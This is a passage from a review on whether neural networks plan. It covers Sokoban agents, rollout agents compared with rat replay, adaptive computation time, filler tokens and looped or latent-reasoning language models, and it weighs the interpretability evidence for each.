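Editing the channels directly worked better than editing with probes. The researchers tried 10,000 times to change the agent's next action. They succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels, compared with 82.5% using a probe for box movements. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They argue that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This test covers only the next action, so it is less demanding than making the agent follow a different route through a whole level.

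The researchers then traced how a route forms:

1. **Start.** Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate the path channels near boxes and targets.
2. **Extend.** Small grids of weights, called kernels, pass this activity to neighbouring squares. For a push to the right, the forward kernel activates the square on the right, where the box would end up. A backward kernel extends routes from targets in the opposite direction. Other kernels add turns, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
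3. **Stop or retreat.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The kernels carry it back along the route, which weakens the route and lets an alternative grow.
4. **Choose.** Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square until the strongest one wins.

Direct tests supported several of these steps. In one large level, a route growing back from a target hit a wall, and negative activity then spread back to an earlier fork, where the route took another direction. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the route continued through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, this kind of edit prevented the backtracking in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative activity also has other functions. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the competing channels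 left both routes active.

The account also helped the researchers fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where routes faded before they reached their destination. As a simplified example, if each square passes on 90% of its activity, about 35% is left after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the route would no longer fade. The same change let the real network solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. A factor of 1.4 could make the activity chaotic and leave the plan stuck in a loop.

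### Other networks and a partial rediscovery

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out the circuit in one network, then checked four more trained from different random starting points. All four had path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in Sokoban networks with other designs, including one that was not recurrent. Their results from another game, Mini Pacman, were preliminary. The two teams share a researcher, so their findings are not fully independent.

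In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed internal plans. The agents had no internet access and did not receive the original paper. Du and Chung had divided that paper's results into 11 findings, and they counted a finding as recovered only if the agents' report stated it and supported it with evidence.

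Over three runs, the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They recovered 99.1% of the findings about probes, 63.9% of those about how plans form and change, and 60.5% of those about edits. They did not recover the finding that the network plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

This supports the claim that planning-related information is easy to find in the network. It supports the other claims less strongly, but the agents could miss a finding without having tried to replicate it. For example, one of the three findings about edits required them to test levels with a short and a long route, so agents that edited the plan successfully in other levels would not have recovered it. Taufeeque and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the bidirectional search, since they found forward and backward kernels in the weights.

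The original results may also have been in the agents' training data. Du and Chung consider this unlikely to explain the agents' success, because other AI research systems recovered at most 19.2% of the findings on average. Chung also worked on the original study, so this check was not independent.

### Search or spreading activation?

The circuit looks more like water spreading through a maze than like someone imagining moves. Each square responds mainly to its neighbours according to fixed rules, and no part of the network has to simulate a whole solution. It is therefore unclear whether the network evaluates the consequences of its plans, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires.

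Bush and colleagues note that the agent abandons routes that would fail and resolves conflicts between boxes. They suggest that its representations act as an implicit model of the world. Taufeeque and colleagues agree in part. They regard the kernels as part of such a model, because the kernels encode where a pushed box will go. They also compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good an action is. A push that helps connect a box to a target gets positive activity, and one that runs into a wall gets negative activity. In their slides on the work, they call this "sort of a value function".

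The comparison is limited because the path channels do not represent the penalty for each step, which should give a longer route a lower value. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects first. If a route grows by one square from each end each round, a gap of 7 squares closes in four rounds and a gap of 13 squares in seven.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the network chooses between routes by setting its activity to represent two partly drawn routes, one 7 squares long and the other 13. When both routes were missing their last two squares, the network chose the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. It therefore selects a route by how soon and how strongly the route connects to the target. This usually favours the best route, but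 it does not measure which route is best.

Taufeeque and colleagues still call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. An earlier project from the same line of research, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a simpler network that solved mazes by marking dead ends as negative and spreading the mark back to the last junction. The write-up calls this network technically a learned optimiser, since it could connect any two points, but notes that it could pursue only a very limited range of goals.

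Spreading activation can be a form of search. A standard algorithm for finding the shortest path on a grid spreads outwards from the goal one square at a time, and this counts as planning because the spread follows the possible moves. The Sokoban network's kernels also encode possible moves, so its activity predicts consequences. But the network mainly evaluates whether a route works, and compares the quality of working routes only indirectly. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning if feasibility counts as a consequence. In earlier work, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition of search, which requires choosing between plans by their predicted outcomes, and the network only partly meets it.

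The biggest gap in the circuit account is how the network coordinates several boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. Yet many of Sokoban's traps come from the order in which the player moves the boxes. The corridor experiments show that the network can take such a conflict into account, but not how. It may have learned a local rule such as "don't push a box onto a square that the player's path will cross". Even this rule would involve looking ahead, because it relies on a path the player has not yet taken.

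Outcome devaluation, the test that separates planning from habit in animals, would show whether the network can also account for an outcome's value. Researchers can't run this test on the current network without retraining it, because its picture of the board doesn't show the value of a target. They could train a new network on levels where each target's colour shows its value, then change a colour after the network has formed a plan. If the decoded routes shifted towards the more valuable target before the player moved, and the agent followed them, the network would be evaluating the targets' value as well as whether a route connects.

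## Agents that learn when to imagine a future

The Sokoban network can't choose how many rounds of computation to run before a move, and researchers had to work out from its activity whether those rounds involved look-ahead. In some other agents, imagining a future is a separate action that carries a penalty. The agent chooses when to take this action, and experimenters can record exactly what it imagined.

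### When thinking is worth the time

In 1991 Russell and Wefald proposed a rule for when to stop thinking, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes. It gives each possible computation a value:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

The agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and act once none does.

In an invented example, an agent at a junction in a maze estimates that the goal is probably to the left. A wrong turn would waste 2,000 milliseconds. Before turning, the agent can spend 120 milliseconds on a rollout, an imagined run through the maze, which points to the correct side 80% of the time.

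| Confidence in left | Expected loss if it acts now | Expected loss after one rollout | Value of the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 800 ms | 400 ms | +280 ms |
| 75% | 500 ms | 400 ms | −20 ms |
| 85% | 300 ms | 300 ms | −120 ms |

At 85% confidence, the agent would go left whatever the rollout showed, so thinking only wastes time. The same is true for a confident rat in Pezzulo and colleagues' model.

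At 75%, whether thinking is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do next. Suppose it can run a second rollout whenever the first points to the right, and the two make independent errors. Thinking then saves 260 milliseconds on average and takes 162, for a net gain of 98 milliseconds, whereas a single rollout gives a net loss of 20. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that researchers often use the simpler one-step calculation because the full one is usually intractable. The one-step calculation can make an agent stop thinking too early, as in this example.

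Either calculation could take longer than the thinking it is meant to regulate, so researchers train agents to learn from experience when thinking helps.

### Early agents with an artificial price

In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to fly a simulated spaceship. The ship could fire its thrusters once and had to reach its mothership 11 time steps later, while up to five planets pulled it off course. Before firing, the agent could simulate up to ten bursts of thrust in a model of the scene. Training minimised the error in the ship's final position plus a fixed penalty for each simulation.

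With five planets, an agent that fired without simulating anything had an average error of 0.583. Agents that always ran a fixed number of simulations reduced this to 0.117 with a learned model and 0.068 with a perfect one. With only one or two planets, running more than two or three simulations hardly helped. The agent that could choose how many to run ran fewer when the penalty for each simulation was higher, and came close to the best trade-off between accuracy and total penalty.

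Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, extended this to flights with several bursts of thrust. Their agent could imagine from its real position or from one it had already imagined, so it could build chains and branches of possible futures. As the penalty for imagining rose, the agent imagined less and finally stopped, and its flying got worse. Value-of-computation theory predicts this, but the part of the agent that chose when to imagine was trained directly on this penalty, so the result mainly shows that the training worked.

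*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gave a Sokoban-playing agent a learned model of the game and 19 imagined steps before each real one. After 50 million frames of training, the agent solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning method without imagination. The researchers could watch the imagined boards before the agent moved. But the agent always took the same number of imagined steps, so they could not infer from its timing when planning helped. Part of the comparison between futures was also built in, because the algorithm gave the agent the average and best predicted return for each possible move.

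### An agent that pays in time

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave people and networks a maze task in which planning used up time. The maze was a 4-by-4 grid with walls and a hidden goal, and a player who left by one edge came back in at the opposite one. Each episode used a new maze and lasted 20 seconds. Once the player found the goal, the game moved them to a random square, and they had to return to the goal as often as they could before time ran out.

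The agent was a recurrent network with 100 units. It could see the walls and its own location, and it had to remember where the goal was. At each point it could move in one of four directions or run a rollout, which worked as follows:

1. The agent's world model picked the most likely location of the goal.
2. The network chose an imagined move using its own current policy, predicted where that move would lead, and repeated this for up to eight moves or until it reached the imagined goal.
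3. The network then returned to its state before the rollout and received two new inputs, the list of imagined moves and a yes-or-no signal for whether they had reached the goal.
4. These inputs changed the network's internal state, and with it the probability of each next action, including another rollout.

A real move took 400 milliseconds and a rollout took 120, so each rollout used up the time for about a third of a move. An agent that never ran a rollout could make 50 moves in an episode. The training did not directly reward informative rollouts, so the agent had to learn from its rewards whether they were worth the time.

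Jensen and colleagues trained five such agents for eight million episodes each. There were about 270 million possible mazes, so most test mazes were new to the agents. Each network's connections stayed fixed after training, so an agent could hold what it learned about a new maze only in its internal activity.

### When the agent thinks, and when people do

The trained agents chose a rollout about 30% of the time. They did so more often when they were far from the goal and when they had just landed on a new square, before their first move.

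Ninety-four people played the same game. Jensen and colleagues measured how quickly each person moved when the screen showed the best route. They treated this as the time needed to see and press a key, and used it to estimate how much of each response time in the normal game was spent thinking. People also thought longer before their first move and when they were far from the goal.

The researchers then made the agents follow each person's path and recorded how likely they were to run a rollout at each step. This probability had an average correlation of 0.19 with the person's thinking time, while distance to the goal alone had a higher correlation of 0.27. Among moves made at the same distance, the correlation between agent and person fell to 0.07, which was still above chance but accounted for only about half a percent of the variation. Single response times are noisy, so no model would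 predict them very well. Even so, most of the match seems to arise because both people and agents think more about longer routes.

People may also have spent some of the "thinking" time working out the maze's layout. A highlighted route removes the need to check where the walls are as well as the need to plan. The agent didn't have to look for the walls because it received their locations as input.

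### What a rollout does to the next choice

The evidence that the agent uses its rollouts is much stronger, because the experimenters could interfere with them. After an agent had found the goal once, they forced it to run a set number of rollouts before returning. The more rollouts it ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed. When they let the rollouts run but blocked the results from reaching the network, the benefit was much smaller. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the agent had imagined rather than from the extra computation.

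Fifteen rollouts take 1.8 seconds, the time for four and a half moves, so an agent can be right to act sooner even when more thinking would help. The agents collected fewer rewards when rollouts were prevented, and also when the same number of rollouts happened at random times, which shows that they had learned when to run rollouts as well as how.

Jensen and colleagues also compared rollouts from the same maze, location and internal state that did or did not reach the imagined goal. A successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first move it had imagined, and an unsuccessful one made it less likely. This satisfies the three conditions Bush and colleagues set for planning: the agent forms a sequence of future actions, predicts whether it will reach the goal, and changes its choice as a result.

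The agents ran more rollouts early in training and relied on them less as they learned. Smaller networks often ran more rollouts than larger ones. Both results fit Hanna and Corrado's argument that an agent benefits from thinking only while its immediate choice falls short of the best one. They also suggest why people think at all in such a simple maze. The agents needed millions of episodes to learn good immediate responses, while people played well after a short explanation.

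### Rollouts compared with rat replay

Jensen and colleagues proposed that replay, the fast sequences of place-cell activity that occur mostly when a rat isn't moving, works like a rollout. In their proposal, the hippocampus supplies the imagined route and the prefrontal cortex uses it to update the choice. Theta sequences could make shorter-range corrections while the animal moves.

To test this, they reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings of three rats over 37 sessions. The rats alternated between a fixed home well and a randomly chosen well, in an arena where the walls and the home well changed between sessions. Before runs home, replays crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home well more often. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, its first step matched the rat's next step 62% of the time, compared with 40% for unsuccessful replays.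 There was no reliable difference before runs to the random well, whose location the rats could not know.

The rollouts resemble replay partly because the researchers designed them to trace routes and to occur only when the agent was stationary. The match between a replay and the rat's next step is also ambiguous, because the rat may have chosen its route before the replay.

The researchers therefore looked at several replays in a row while the rat stayed put. If each replay improves the rat's plan, later ones should reach home more often, and they did. The rise from the first replay to the third was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the rise from the first to the second was not quite significant (p = 0.07). However, this analysis covered only pauses with at least three replays. If rats tend to stop after a successful replay, the first two will mostly have failed in those pauses,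 and success will appear to rise. The rats had to wait between 5 and 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The wait also made it impossible to compare *when* rats and agents think. Time spent thinking carried little or no penalty for the rats, and they did not stay longer when home was further away.

### Does replay predict the next choice?

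*Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) provides the best-known evidence that replay supports planning. Four rats searched an arena two metres across with 36 wells. They alternated between looking for chocolate in an unknown well and returning to a home well, whose location changed each day. While a rat paused elsewhere, its replays often ended at the home well, and they matched the path it was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This held even during the first 19 trials of the day, when every trip home began from a new place, so simple repeats of earlier runs can't explain it.

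In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the home well was also where rats had repeatedly found a reward. They designed a task to separate the next choice from past rewards. Four rats had to find which of eight arms contained food and keep returning to it. After 4 to 15 rewards, the food moved without warning. Before each choice, the rats waited at one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave them plenty of time to plan.

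While rats searched for the food's new location, they most often replayed the arm that had previously held it. This arm accounted for about 20% of the replays of distant places, roughly twice the usual rate for an arm. Rats replayed the arm they would choose next only slightly more than usual, and not every rat did so. They also replayed arms they had not visited recently more than ones they had just visited.

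None of this predicted what the rats did. When they chose wrongly after finding the food, they had replayed the correct arm about as often as on correct trials, and one rat had replayed it more often. Rats were no more or less likely to return to the old food location after replaying it. Replay of the current food location became clearly more common only after about five rewards, which supports the idea that rewards had built up the home-well replays in the earlier experiment.

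But reward history doesn't explain all of Pfeiffer and Foster's results, because the rats' replays also matched the coming path when they were going somewhere other than home. The tasks also differed. Each arm in the eight-arm maze was a short, familiar run, so the rats had to remember which arm gave a reward but had no new route to work out, and imagining the run would have had little value. The results from Gillespie and colleagues are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that replay helps rats find unfamiliar routes. They are strong evidence that replay alone doesn't show that a rat is planning its next move.

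Other experiments suggest that replay's role varies. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they tended to replay paths they had visited less in the recent past. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* found that rats' replay predicted their choices around the time they adjusted to a change in rewards, but not on an earlier day, when they had seen the change but not yet adjusted to it.

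Replay is unlikely to be what happens when a rat pauses at a fork. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats chose between safe arms and arms with a shock. The vast majority of replays occurred at the main reward site between trials, and very few occurred at the choice point. Papale and colleagues likewise found no ripples at the choice point during VTE.

A third possibility is that replay plans for later. In Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, each simulated replay updates the value of one action, and the most useful updates come first:

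priority = gain × need

Gain is how much the update would improve the choice at that point, and need reflects how likely the agent is to get there. Replay stops when the next update is no longer worth the time. The model also includes the value of gaining information. In one example, the agent chooses between an option with a known 51% chance of reward and one whose chance is uncertain but averages 50%. The model replays the uncertain option first, because if it turns out to be better, the agent can keep choosing it.

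This might explain why rats replay places they have not visited for a while, since the food could have moved there. Such replay would be planning ahead of time rather than deliberation, but it should still change behaviour eventually. Gillespie and colleagues found no consistent link between replay of the old food location and visits to it over the following trials. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* proposes a simpler explanation, in which principles of memory determine what the brain replays and any benefit to later choices is a side effect.

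### Planning without stopping

Jensen and colleagues' agent cannot move while it plans. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its agent plays games such as Pac-Man, in which the ghosts keep moving while the agent plans. A small network sets a planning time of one to four frames based on the current state of the game. The planner then simulates 32 possible continuations for each frame of planning time. Meanwhile the agent keeps playing with quick, unplanned moves, and it makes the planned move on the last frame. The planner accounts for the quick moves, so the move it chooses suits the position the agent will be in by then.

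A good move that arrives late may be worse than a quick one, so the designers did not have to add a separate penalty for thinking. In all five games they tested, the agent did better when it could vary its planning time than with any fixed amount.

Whether planning produces a pause can depend on the task as much as on the planner. In Pac-Man, the agent keeps moving throughout its longest planning periods, so an observer who counted pauses would miss them all. In timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the board stays still while the agent's clock runs down, so the same kind of planning appears as a pause.

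Some newer agents make similar choices about explicit plans or imagined futures. The language-model agent in *Learning When to Plan* (2025) decides at every step whether to write a new plan or keep the old one. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) trains an agent to predict how many steps ahead it needs to imagine, and balances success against the amount of imagining. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), the agent produces predicted images between its proposed actions and can compare several futures before it acts.

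### A case where the answer is known

Researchers can use Jensen and colleagues' agent to check whether a test for planning gives the right answer, which they can't do with a rat or with most trained networks. The agent's log shows when each rollout occurred and what it contained, and experiments show how each one changed the next choice. Researchers could give an analyst only the agent's movements and network activity, ask when it was planning, and compare the answer with the log.

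The version with blocked feedback would make a good control because it pauses to run rollouts, but their results can't influence what it does. A decoder could still find routes to the goal in its activity. Those routes would often match the agent's next move, because the same policy produces both the imagined moves and the real ones. An analyst who relied on that match, as much of the work on replay does, could wrongly conclude that this agent was planning. Only a test that changed the content of a rollout, or blocked it, would reliably tell the two versions apart.

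The agent is less useful for estimating how often pauses have other causes. Every one of its pauses contains a rollout by design, since it has no cues to look for and no separate action for waiting. A test that works on the agent could also miss planning that takes other forms, such as the Sokoban network's gradual route-building.

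## Extra computation steps without any visible plan

Jensen and colleagues' agent pauses only to imagine routes, but extra computation steps also help other networks solve problems that involve no actions or consequences. For example, with more steps, a network can get much better at telling whether a row of 64 numbers, each 1, −1 or 0, contains an odd number of 1s.

Delay can help a network in at least three ways, and only search over futures is planning.

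| Benefit | What the delay adds | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More serial steps | Computations that each build on the one before | The network improves on problems whose steps have to happen in order |
| More parallel workspace | Room to compute and hold more things at once | Extra room helps even when the longest chain of steps stays the same length |
| Search over futures | Predictions of where possible actions lead | The network's activity represents those outcomes, and changing it changes the choice |

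Thinking steps gave the Sokoban network more serial computation, but researchers needed probes and edits to show that the network used it to build routes.

### A network that learns when to stop

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network decide how many times to update its state before answering. The method, known as ACT, adds a halting unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each update. It works as follows:

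1. The network updates its state and produces a provisional answer and a halting value.
2. It adds the halting value to the earlier ones for the same input.
3. If the total is at least 0.99, the network stops. Otherwise it updates again.
4. Each provisional answer gets a weight equal to its halting value, except the last. The last answer's weight is the remainder, which brings the total to exactly 1.
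5. The final answer is the weighted average of the provisional ones.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops at the third update. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the final answer is:

0.3 × first answer + 0.5 × second answer + 0.2 × third answer

If the three provisional answers put the chance of an odd count at 20%, 60% and 90%, and their weights are 30%, 50% and 20%, the final answer is 54%. The last answer gets the least weight, although it had the most computation behind it.

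A network with no reason to hurry would tend to keep going for as long as possible, so training also charges for time:

total loss = prediction error + τ × (number of updates + remainder)

The time penalty, τ, sets how heavily training penalizes each unit. In the example, the penalized total is three updates plus the remainder of 0.2, or 3.2 units. Training can't gradually adjust a whole number of updates, but it can shrink the remainder by raising the earlier halting values. If the first value rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the halting values would sum to 1 at the second update, and the penalized total would fall to 2.5 units. Graves found that the results depended heavily on τ and that there was no obvious way to choose it.

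On the odd-or-even problem, a network without ACT was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. At intermediate penalties, the network took more updates when there were more numbers to check. In a separate addition task, the networks that used the fewest updates took about one per digit. These gains come from serial steps and show that a network can benefit from a delay, and learn how long to delay, without simulating the future.

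However, more time did not always mean a harder problem. In a task that required chains of logical operations, some networks took more than ten updates to work out a single operation.

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) made the stopping rule probabilistic. Each halting value is now the chance of stopping at that step if the network has not already stopped. With the same three values, the network has a 30% chance of stopping after the first step, 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% after the second and 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14% after the third. In the remaining 21% of cases it continues. The network uses the answer from the step at which it stops, without averaging across steps.

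Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on rows with up to 48 numbers to check and tested it on rows with 49 to 96. It was almost always right and took about five steps, compared with about three on a version of the task that didn't require extrapolation. ACT did no better than chance. However, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that a method similar to PonderNet's was unstable on binary addition and often ended up with an almost deterministic stopping rule.

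### Pausing on meaningless tokens

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and process it in a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes one list of numbers per token. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (*Think before you speak*, 2023) added meaningless "pause" tokens after a question and ignored the model's output until it had processed the last one.

If a question has 100 tokens and the experimenters add 10 pauses, each layer computes 110 lists instead of 100, but the number of layers stays the same. Pauses therefore let the model do more computation in parallel without adding steps in sequence. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, adds both, because the model reads back each token it writes. If a model with 24 layers writes 10 tokens, information can pass through roughly 240 layers in sequence.

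A model could ignore the pauses, since they carry no information. Goyal and colleagues found that their effect depended on when they were first introduced in training. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model on nine tasks. Pretraining is the initial training on general text, and fine-tuning is later training on a particular task.

| Pauses in pretraining | Pauses in fine-tuning | Pauses when answering | Result compared with no pauses |
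|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Better on eight tasks |
| No | Yes | Yes | Mostly mild gains on about five tasks, the same or worse on the others |
| Yes | No | No | Clear gains on two tasks |
| No | No | Full stops instead of pauses | No gain |

The third row shows that pretraining with pauses had some benefit of its own, but on most tasks the model needed the delay itself. The largest gain was 18%, on questions about a passage of text, while accuracy on school maths problems rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. This difference is consistent with pauses adding workspace, because questions about a passage require comparing many parts of it, while a maths problem requires steps in order. But it is weak evidence because the model was so poor at maths.

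Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, designed a task that would benefit from extra workspace. The model receives a list of numbers and has to determine whether any three add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. For example, 15, 62 and 33 do, because each column adds up to 10. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. If each filler dot after the question handles one pair, the next layer can check every pair for a matching third number at the same time.

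On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a small transformer was right 100% of the time with dots and 66% without them, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long. Pfau and colleagues then froze most of the network and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. With 60% of the dots, it was right 98% of the time. This is expected if the network used the dots for its computation, because there were about twice as many dots as pairs of numbers.

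The model learned this only because half of its training examples showed the sums of the pairs written out. When it trained on dots alone, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. It also didn't learn to use the dots from examples in which each written step depended on the one before.

Theory suggests that dots can help a transformer only with problems that split into parallel pieces, however many dots there are. Deciding whether any path connects two points in an arbitrarily large network probably can't be split this way, but a transformer can solve it with a long enough written chain of thought. Finding a route through a maze requires solving this problem, so dots alone probably can't give a transformer a general method for planning routes. They could still help it search a small maze.

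### Hidden arithmetic in large language models

Early tests found that commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots. Some larger models now benefit from them without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without letting them write out their reasoning. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

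To see what the model computed during the filler, the researchers then used the logit lens, which converts activity in a middle layer into the tokens it would produce if that layer were the final one. When the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the lens typically shows the first number (74) early in the filler and the second (6) later. The sum (80) appears in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got such a question wrong, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing.

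Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on this activity by replacing the stored activity at the filler positions with activity from a different question. In one task, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the two-number task, replacing the activity at only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read produced 93% of the effect.

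These edits resemble the ones that changed the Sokoban network's routes, and they are good evidence that the hidden computation matters. But the activity represents facts and partial sums rather than the consequences of actions, so the edits are not evidence of planning. Someone who saw only that the model did better after a row of dots could not tell whether it had planned or done some other computation.

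Filler helps even though the equations have to be solved in order and filler adds no layers. In the logit lens, the intermediate results appear in the same order of layers with filler as when the model answers immediately, but spread across more positions. When the model writes out its reasoning, each result instead appears just before the model writes it. This suggests that filler helps the model make better use of the serial steps it already has. The researchers caution that they compared the patterns only by eye and on one task.

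### Running the same layers again

A looped, or recurrent-depth, language model adds serial steps by passing its activity through the same layers several times before it produces each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built one called Huginn (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). Its first two layers encode the text, the next four form the loop, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

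On a set of school maths problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and 35% with 32, by the stricter of two marking rules. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model had trained with an average of about 32 loops and hardly ever with just one. A fairer comparison is with a similar network that had no loop, which solved 1.8% of the problems early in training, when the looped model solved 9.0%, although the looped model also used far more computation per token.

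In these tests Huginn could also write out its reasoning. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told it to give only the answer, in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, it solved 3.1% of the problems with four loops and 4.9% with 32. Using more loops, up to 256, did not improve on this. The loops therefore seem to help the model write each step of its reasoning, but they are a poor substitute for writing the steps.

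Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden steps in simple sums. If a model works out 2 × 3 + 1 in stages, its activity should favour 6 before it favours 7. Across 67 sums that Huginn got right, the intermediate and final results both became likely in the first few loops, but the final result was more likely. In most cases, the intermediate result moved ahead at around the sixth loop, which could mean the model was rechecking its answer. This is weak evidence against hidden steps, partly because the decoding methods disagreed. In one layer, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships" where another method found numbers.

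Other looped models also appear to refine one prediction. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models. In six of them, the first loop settled 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answer, and later loops mostly strengthened the same prediction. Huginn was slower, with 33% of tokens settled after one loop and 90% after 8 to 11 loops.

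More loops could also make predictions worse. The Ouro models were trained with four loops, and they predicted the next token of a question less well when the researchers ran them for six. In two versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning, the loops changed more first guesses from right to wrong than from wrong to right. However, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, compared models trained with one, two, four or eight loops and found that more loops usually gave better results.

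In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that each loop usually repeats the stages of an ordinary network, from combining information across tokens to refining the prediction. In three of the four models they studied closely, the activity soon settled into a cycle in which each layer returned to nearly the same state on every loop.

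In a rollout, each loop would represent a later moment in an imagined future, so the activity should keep changing until the imagined sequence ended instead of settling. But settling doesn't rule out planning, because the Sokoban network also settles on one of several competing routes. To tell whether a network is planning, researchers have to decode what its activity represents as it settles. In the looped models, they have mostly found candidates for the next token.

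### Thoughts that hold several options

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim in this line of work that a model is searching. A language model normally turns its final activity into one token, then reads that token back. The paper's method, Coconut, skips the token and feeds the activity back in as the next input. Each "continuous thought" adds another full pass through the layers, which gives the model more serial computation. The model also doesn't have to commit to a single word, so one thought might represent several possible next steps.

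Coconut trains a small model, GPT-2, on written reasoning and then replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts, one stage at a time. The test puzzles consisted of statements such as "every cat is a mammal". To answer, the model had to find a chain of statements from the starting point to the right category, and many chains led elsewhere. A model that wrote out its reasoning often invented links or followed a real chain to the wrong category, and the Coconut model was more accurate. Accuracy also improved as continuous thoughts replaced more of the written steps.

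Hao and colleagues examined the thoughts by making the model switch back to words partway through. They concluded that it kept several paths open and gradually eliminated the wrong ones, much like breadth-first search, which explores all the options at one depth before going deeper.

Finding a path through linked statements is the same kind of problem as finding a route through a maze, so this is much closer to planning than adding atomic numbers is. However, any model gives some probability to several options when the next step is uncertain. To show search, researchers need evidence that the model follows each option further and drops options because of where they lead. They could remove one path from a continuous thought and check whether the model misses answers along that path but still finds the others.

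*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports another problem with Coconut. When it had fewer continuous thoughts than usual, it tended to jump to the final answer instead of writing out the remaining steps. When a model skips these steps, its output shows little about the paths it was still considering. A change to the training fixed this and made the model substantially more accurate when it reasoned entirely without words.

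### Do hard inputs get more time, as hard choices do in rats?

Rats show more VTE when a choice seems to need more thought. Similarly, ACT and PonderNet usually take more steps on longer problems. VTE also declines with practice, and PonderNet reproduces this decline. In one test, training initially favoured about ten steps, but the network settled on about three. Neither this decline nor the increase on more demanding problems requires look-ahead.

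Graves's experiment with text helps distinguish difficulty from indecision as a cause of pausing. A network predicted an encyclopedia one character at a time, and ACT let it use more computation steps for some characters. It paused at the spaces between words and for longer at commas and full stops. It did not pause at random ID numbers, where many digits were about equally likely but more computation could not help. If indecision between equally likely options had caused the pauses, they should have been longest there. Rats in Restaurant Row do slow down when an offer is close to their threshold, but judging the offer more carefully may still help them.

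Graves suggested that the network used the extra time it spent at full stops to predict the next stretch of text. That would be a form of look-ahead, but he did not examine the network's activity to check, and the extra time hardly improved its predictions.

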